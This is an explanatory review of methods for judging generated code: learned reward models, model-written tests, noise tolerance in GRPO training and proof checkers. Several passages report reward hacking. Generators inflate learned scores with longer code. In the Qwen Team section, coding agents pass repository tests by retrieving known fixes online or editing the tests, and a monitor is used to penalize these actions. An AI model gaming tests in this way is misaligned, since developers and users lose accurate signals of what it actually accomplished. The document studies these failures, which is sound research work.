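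Some runs are too long for an evaluator to read in full. When Shum and colleagues limited their reward model to 32,000 tokens, only 12.5% of Qwen3-Coder-Max's runs fit, and selection solved 67.4% of the tasks, hardly more than a single attempt. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, every run fit, and selection solved 74.4%. This shows that an evaluator needs to see the whole run, but not that it judges long runs as well as short ones. None of these studies trained an evaluator on short tasks alone and tested it on long ones, so they leave open whether evaluators of repository changes generalize from easy tasks to hard ones.

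### Bugs that people had missed

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026). By October 26, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026).

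The audits show that models can help experts find serious bugs in important software that earlier reviews had missed. A working attack also proves that a flaw is real, regardless of how reliable the model is. But a successful audit doesn't show how many false reports the researchers discarded, how much of the work they did themselves, or how many flaws remain. Audits also differ from everyday code review in how many false alarms are acceptable. Under OpenAI's formula, a flaw that threatens most websites is worth reporting even if it is unlikely to be real, but a reviewer using the same threshold on an ordinary pull request would raise far too many false alarms.

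In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 benchmark tasks as possibly broken, and human engineers judged 249 of them (87%) to be broken. The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the number of broken tasks the filter missed is unknown.

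## Learned scores compared with unit tests

A developer with several candidate programs can run them on official tests, have a model write new tests and run those, or ask a reward model for scores without running anything. The same three signals can reward a generator during training. They differ in what they need for a new problem, what each judgment costs and how they tend to go wrong:

| Signal | What a new problem needs | Cost of a judgment | Typical error |
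|---|---|---|---|
| Official tests | A trusted solution and well-chosen inputs | Running the program | Accepting programs that fail on untested inputs |
| Model-written tests | A model that can work out the right outputs | Writing the tests and running the program | Rejecting correct programs because an expected output is wrong |
| Execution-free score | Only the problem statement | One pass through the reward model | Overrating programs that look right |

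The last row leaves out the cost of labeling the reward model's training programs, usually with tests on other problems.

### Selection among eight programs

The *CodeScaler* experiments compare model-written tests with learned scores. The test-based method, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes eight programs and eight tests, and CURE picks the program that passes the most tests. On LiveCodeBench, CURE solved 43.6% of the problems. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, solved 37.7% when choosing among eight programs from the same generator. CodeScaler solved 41.3%, which closes about 60% of the gap between Skywork-Reward-V2 and CURE.

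CodeScaler describes its selection as comparable to CURE's over four benchmarks and about ten times as fast. On 467 Codeforces problems, CURE took an average of 3.20 seconds per problem to write and run its tests, while CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds to score the eight programs. Neither figure includes the time the generator needs to write those programs. If that took three seconds, CodeScaler would cut the user's total wait roughly in half, from 6.2 seconds to 3.3. About two-thirds of CURE's time went into writing tests, so a developer who already had tests would save much less by switching to a learned score.

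General-purpose reward models are weak at choosing among candidate programs. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called AceCodeRM specifically on code. When it chose among 16 programs by Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 47.7% over several benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for a single greedy program. Three highly ranked general reward models scored between 37.3% and 42.5%, so one of them did worse than the single greedy program.

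AceCodeRM also helped more when a weaker model wrote the programs. With 64 programs per problem, the 7-billion-parameter version closed 43% of the gap between random choice and perfect selection for Mistral-7B, the weakest generator. It closed 36% for Llama-3.1-8B and 24% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the strongest. One would expect the opposite, because AceCodeRM started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and learned from that model's programs. As in *CodeJudgeBench*, these averages can't separate the effect of a stronger generator from that of harder problems.

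### Tests written by a model

*CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write tests. The model is given a problem with a correct program and writes tests for it. It loses reward if a test crashes or contradicts the program. Otherwise, its reward depends on how many of the program's branches (the paths the code can take) the tests run. Covering the last few branches earns the most reward, because a model otherwise tends to test typical inputs and skip cases such as an empty list.

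The researchers select a program by running every candidate on many generated test suites and choosing the one that passes the most. For programs by GPT-4o-mini, this raised the share of correct choices from 71.3% with random selection to 76.9% on MBPP+, and from 34.9% to 39.3% on 168 LiveCodeBench problems. Tests written by Llama 3.1 70B gave 75.0% and 38.6%, so a small specialized model can write tests for this purpose as well as a much larger general one.

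Voting can tolerate some wrong tests. Shi and colleagues derive a condition on p, the probability that a test's expected output is right:

p ≥ (1 + √((2/M) × ln(N(1 − q)/(1 − q′)))) / (1 + c)

Here N is the number of programs, M the number of test suites, q the chance that a program is correct, q′ the desired chance of choosing correctly, and c the share of branches the tests cover. Suppose there are eight programs, each with a 30% chance of being correct, the tests cover 95% of the branches, and the goal is to choose correctly 90% of the time. Then p must be at least 66% with 100 suites and at least 84% with 20.

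The condition assumes that the suites are independent. But if the model misreads the problem, it will probably make the same mistake in most of its suites, and adding more suites will only make the wrong answer win by a larger margin.

Even on fairly easy problems, the expected outputs in model-written tests are often wrong. On HumanEval+, 12.8% of the small model's tests ran without crashing but had the wrong expected output. The figure was 15.8% on MBPP+ and 21.0% on LeetCode problems. For GPT-4o, the figures were 17.2%, 29.9% and 25.1%, respectively.

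A model can work out the correct output for a short list without running a program. For a large input, it needs a correct, fast program, which would already be a solution to the problem.

One problem in rStarCoder, a collection of synthetic problems, is to count the ways to plant 2n − 2 spaces with four types of flower so that exactly n flowers of one type stand in a row, where n can be as large as 30. To build the tests, rStarCoder used a model to write 16 solutions and kept the outputs that a majority agreed on. The final tests stop at n = 9, probably because the solutions didn't agree on larger inputs. A program that tries the possibilities one by one therefore passes, although it explores about 33,000 paths when n is 9 and more than 10^17 when n is 30.

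To build AceCodeRM's training set, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write about 20 tests for each of 124,000 questions, then had a stronger model write one solution per question. They deleted every test that the solution failed, and every question with fewer than five tests left, which removed 30% of the questions. This filter removes tests on which the two models disagree, but it keeps wrong tests when both models make the same error. It probably also removes hard questions more often than easy ones, since models disagree more on hard questions.

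The small test writer is given the candidate program while writing tests for it, and in training that program was always correct. When it is given a wrong program during selection, it may write a test that expects the program's actual output instead of the correct output, and the wrong program will then pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can filter out wrong programs but can't establish that a program is correct.

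### Training the test writer and the generator together

*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests. Rewarding each test by the share of correct programs that pass it soon leads the model to write trivial tests, because a test that every program passes gets the full reward.

Nunez and Najafirad instead reward a test for how much its results reveal about program quality. The model writes 16 programs for a problem, and official tests give each one a pass rate. The reward is the mutual information between these pass rates and the new test's results, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

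Suppose four programs pass 100%, 75%, 25% and 0% of the official tests:

- A new test that all four pass reveals nothing and earns 0.
- A test that the first two pass and the last two fail earns 1 bit.
- A test with the opposite results also carries 1 bit of information, but it favors the worse programs. The method checks the direction of the relationship and gives it 0.

The reward can still be too high. A test that only the first and third programs pass also earns the full 1 bit, although it ranks the 25% program above the 75% one. This happens because all four pass rates differ, so a program's pass rate always determines its result on the new test. Ties in pass rate among the 16 programs will reduce the problem but not remove it.

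The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on five benchmarks from 30.2% to 35.9%. Training the model only to write programs gave 33.5%, so also learning to write tests added 2.4 points. With the simpler reward for passing correct programs, the average was 33.9%.

It is less clear whether the model became better at choosing programs. Nunez and Najafirad used it with CodeT, an earlier method that samples eight programs and ranks them by the model's own tests. CodeT's average rose from 39.0% with the original model to 42.5% with the new one, which they take as evidence of better tests. But the new model also writes better programs, and selection added only 6.5 points for it, compared with 8.8 for the original. The smaller gain doesn't show whether the tests got better or worse, because a better generator leaves less to gain from selection.

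The method also needs official tests for every training problem. Without them, the model's programs and tests could contain the same wrong answer, and the reward would not correct it.

### How CodeScaler rewards a generator

CodeScaler's developers made its training data from an ordinary reinforcement-learning run:

1. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 250 steps with GRPO on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with carefully checked tests. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and the reward depended on passing every test.
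2. They discarded the first 100 steps. From the rest, they collected 52,574 pairs, each with one program that passed all the tests and one that failed at least one.
3. They added pairs in which the worse program was written for a different problem, so that the reward model would learn to check whether a program addresses the task.
4. They trained Skywork-Reward-V2 further on these pairs.

If the better program in a pair scores r₁ and the worse one r₂, the penalty is

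−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The penalty is about 0.13 when the better program scores two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of zero has no particular meaning, and a valid program can have a negative score.

During training, the generator sometimes writes code that isn't valid Python. Tests reject such code automatically, but a reward model may give it a high score. CodeScaler therefore gives a reward of zero to any answer that doesn't contain exactly one block of code that Python can parse. It also converts the score r of every valid program to ln(1 + e^r), which is always positive, so even a poor valid program gets a higher reward than a broken one. For example, a score of −2 becomes 0.13 and a score of 5 becomes 5.01.

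The table gives the average share of correct programs on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and Codeforces after training on the DeepCoder problems:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Official tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.3 |

The CodeScaler paper attributes the model's advantage over the tests to its finer scores, which let it prefer the closest attempt even when all eight programs for a problem fail. This is plausible, but the experiment compares CodeScaler only with an all-or-nothing test reward. A fairer comparison would have rewarded programs by the share of tests they pass, which also distinguishes between failed attempts. The 1.6-point lead for the 8B generator is also small enough that another training run might have changed it.

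CodeScaler had another advantage: it had already learned from the test results of an entire training run on the same problems. It is therefore better described as a way to reuse test results than as a replacement for tests. Its most useful property may be that what it learned carries over to problems with poor tests or none. On KodCode, whose tests were written by a model, the 8B generator averaged 35.3% with CodeScaler's reward and 33.5% with KodCode's own tests.

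The quality of the tests used to label a reward model's training data still matters. A generator trained on rStarCoder problems scored 28.2% on CodeContests when its rewards came from a second reward model, trained on programs labeled by KodCode's weak tests. A generator trained with the original CodeScaler scored 30.8%, and one trained with rStarCoder's own tests scored 29.4%.

The largest experiment added 20,000 problems that had no tests. The 8B generator reached 39.6%, which the paper presents as a gain of 14.6 points without any test cases. But CodeScaler had already reached 38.6% with the DeepCoder problems alone, so the added problems contributed about one point.

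### Why some learned rewards fail

In the same large experiment, training with Skywork-Reward-V2 collapsed. The generator's answers grew very long and its rewards fell rapidly. Training with AceCodeRM didn't collapse, but the generator got steadily worse.

The checks for valid code explain a small part of the difference. When the researchers added these checks and the converted scores to Skywork-Reward-V2 on the DeepCoder problems, the 8B generator's average rose from 29.3% to about 32.0%. Replacing Skywork-Reward-V2 with CodeScaler raised it by another 6.6 points, so the larger gain came from the pairs used to train the reward model.

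A reward model's skill at selection doesn't predict how well it will work in training. This table compares the average best-of-8 score with the average score of an 8B generator trained on each model's rewards:

| Reward model | Best-of-8 selection | Generator after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.8 | 37.2 |
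| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.2 | 38.6 |

Another table in the paper gives 42.9 instead of 44.2 for the largest CodeScaler. The smallest CodeScaler was the worst at selection, but training with it produced a better generator than training with Skywork-Reward-V2, even with the checks for valid code. The SWE-RM experiments showed a similar mismatch between selection and training on repository tasks.

CodeScaler may have worked better in training because it learned from programs like those it would later judge. Its pairs came from a generator undergoing reinforcement learning on many of the same problems, so they included the kinds of mistakes such a generator makes. Close familiarity isn't essential, though. CodeScaler had learned only from the 8B model's programs, but the stronger Qwen3-14B scored 4.2 points higher when trained with it than with unit tests. This is evidence that a reward model can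 judge programs from a stronger model than the one it learned from, at least within one model family and on familiar problems.

Zeng and colleagues had mixed results when they used AceCodeRM as a reward. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the generator averaged 51.5% with AceCodeRM and 50.9% with test rewards. Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base, it averaged 49.1% with AceCodeRM and 52.3% with test rewards. AceCodeRM raised that model's HumanEval score from 61.6% to 83.5% but lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 28.7% to 25.7%. They suspect reward hacking, but don't report whether AceCodeRM's scores kept rising as the programs got worse, which would have been more direct evidence of it.

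CodeScaler has weaknesses that a generator could exploit. Its developers found that the wrong programs it scored highest in a batch were 28% longer than the correct programs it scored highest, and contained 37% more keywords associated with algorithms. In one problem, a string of ones and zeros represents black and white balls, and the program must count the swaps of neighboring balls needed to move all the black ones to the right. For `10`, a correct program counts the black balls to the left of each white one and returns the right answer, 1. A wrong program counts those to the right and returns 0. CodeScaler gave the correct program a score of 3.9 and the wrong one 7.5. The wrong program was more than twice as long and full of explanatory comments.

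The 8B generator didn't appear to exploit this preference. When the researchers extended its training from 250 to 650 steps, both CodeScaler's scores and the share of correct programs kept rising.

### Did the evaluators face harder problems?

None of these experiments trains an evaluator only on easy problems and then tests it on harder ones. CodeScaler learned from DeepCoder problems of mixed difficulty, and its CodeContests test set has only problems from the two lowest difficulty levels. AceCodeRM's generators trained on the hardest quarter of its questions, but the reward model had learned from questions across the whole set. Shi and colleagues report results by benchmark and don't control the difficulty of the training problems.

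Nunez and Najafirad come closest to testing whether learned evaluators for code generalize from easy problems to hard ones. They trained only on CodeContests problems at the two lowest difficulty levels, and their 7B model's score on Codeforces rose from 5.4% to 8.5%. However, that score measures how well the model writes programs, not how well it judges them, and the paper doesn't report how hard the Codeforces problems were.

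In CodeScaler's trial with looser labels, which counted programs as good if they passed more than 70% of the tests, the generator's average score fell mainly because its score on the basic exercises in MBPP dropped from 75.9% to 71.1%. Its score on Codeforces rose from 19.6% to 21.4%. Partly correct programs may be useful examples when few programs are fully correct. The result suggests that the best labels for easy problems may not be the best for hard ones, but one training run isn't enough to establish this.

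### How much random error training can absorb

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports training Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP exercises with some test results deliberately made wrong. The model wrote programs in groups of 16 for each exercise. In the main version, a single random draw for each group decided whether to swap all its passes and failures.

With correct rewards, the trained model passed an average of 89.0% of the tests on 90 other exercises. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the average by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the model's best score was 8 points lower than with correct rewards, and at 50% it was 30 points lower.

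GRPO tolerates so much of this noise because it learns from each program's advantage A, the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average. Reversing every result in the group turns A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 20%, the generator still receives 60% of the correct signal on average, in the right direction. At p = 50%, the correct and incorrect signals cancel on average.

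Other random errors lower scores more. The best score was 90.0% with correct rewards and 89.1% when results were reversed for 10% of whole groups. It fell to 86.4% when results were reversed for 10% of individual programs, and to 85.4% when 10% of individual test results were reversed. Reversing individual results changes which programs in a group look best, so GRPO compares them wrongly. The 20% figure therefore applies to an unusually mild kind of error, on easy exercises.

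Another experiment used a language model's errors instead of random ones. The model read each program and predicted, without running it, whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the generator's score peaked early at 70.4% and fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. There was only one training run per judge, but a falling score with rising rewards is what one would expect from reward hacking.

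### Errors that a generator can exploit

Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones because they reward the same kind of wrong program every time, so the generator can learn to write more programs of that kind.

A simple model shows why this matters more on hard problems. Suppose 30% of a generator's programs are correct, and the evaluator accepts those, always accepts another 1% that are wrong, and rejects the rest. If training makes all accepted programs more likely by the same factor until the rejected ones disappear, 30 out of 31 programs, or 97%, will be correct. On a harder problem, where only 1% of the programs are correct at first and the evaluator accepts the same share of wrong ones, only half will be correct after training. A learned score can do worse, because it may be higher for the wrong program than for the correct one, as CodeScaler's was with the colored balls.

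*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that any fixed reward eventually fails because tests, reward models and written checklists only approximate what a user wants. As a generator becomes more capable, it finds more ways to satisfy the approximation without doing the task. The paper concludes that developers must keep improving the evaluator along with the generator.

Its clearest evidence comes from repository tasks, where a coding agent can pass the tests by finding the original developers' fix online or by changing the tests. The team had already removed later changes from each repository's history and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but agents still retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of training runs. Those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training rewarded retrieving solutions.

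The researchers then trained one agent with tests alone and another with a monitor that reads the record of each run and penalizes suspicious actions. On three versions of SWE-bench, the agent trained with tests alone passed 68.8% of the tasks on average, but 28.6 percentage points of this came from runs that the monitor flagged. The monitored agent passed 61.1%, with 0.6 points from flagged runs. It therefore solved 60.5% of the tasks legitimately, compared with 40.2% for the other agent, although the other agent looked better on test results alone.

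The researchers used the same monitor to penalize cheating in training and to identify legitimate solutions afterwards, so the size of the improvement depends on the monitor. If an agent learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed, its solutions would have counted as legitimate. The researchers reduce this risk by regularly reviewing new runs and adding any tricks they find to the monitor's list, but an independent check of the final runs would have been stronger evidence.

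A similar failure occurred when a model judged websites from their source code and screenshots. The generator learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. When the researchers replaced this judge with one that clicks through the site in a real browser and evaluates what happens, the code stayed about the same length and the generator did better on new tasks.

These experiments show that a fixed reward can fail as a generator improves, but not that it always will, or how soon. CodeScaler's extended run showed no such failure in 650 steps. Contest problems may offer fewer ways to exploit the reward, because the generator only writes a program, while a coding agent can search for the answer or edit the files that evaluate its work. The random-noise experiments don't contradict the Qwen Team's findings either, because they were designed to exclude errors that stay the same from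 one attempt to the next.

Faulty tests can also distort an easy-to-hard comparison. The Qwen Team had a coding agent check whether each repository task was clear and whether its tests matched the description. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to fail this check than tasks it usually solved. A set of "hard" tasks chosen by low solve rate will therefore include many broken tasks along with the difficult ones, and an evaluator's low accuracy on the broken tasks may be a poor measure of its judgment.

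### Qualities beyond passing tests

A program can pass every test and still be hard to read, unpleasant to use or different from what the user had in mind. To evaluate websites, the Qwen Team uses checklists averaging 26 items per task. About 38% of the items concern whether the site works, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout and similar matters. Only a person or a learned evaluator can judge many of these items.

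Such judgments are more reliable for comparing models than for comparing individual answers. The checklist scores ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between two websites. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual answers, so a checklist that ranks models well could still be a poor reward.

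Proof checkers offer a third signal of correctness. The Qwen Team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is correct, but the theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct. Training could therefore reward a generator only when a checker accepts a proof that its program meets a formal specification. Unlike a test suite, an accepted proof covers every input the specification allows, including the large ones that rStarCoder's tests missed.

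This moves the opportunity for reward hacking to the specification. A generator that writes its own specification could make it too weak to rule out incorrect programs, so someone else has to write it or check that it is strong enough. The reward is also harder to get than one from tests, because a correct program gets nothing without an accepted proof, and early in training most correct programs may lack one.
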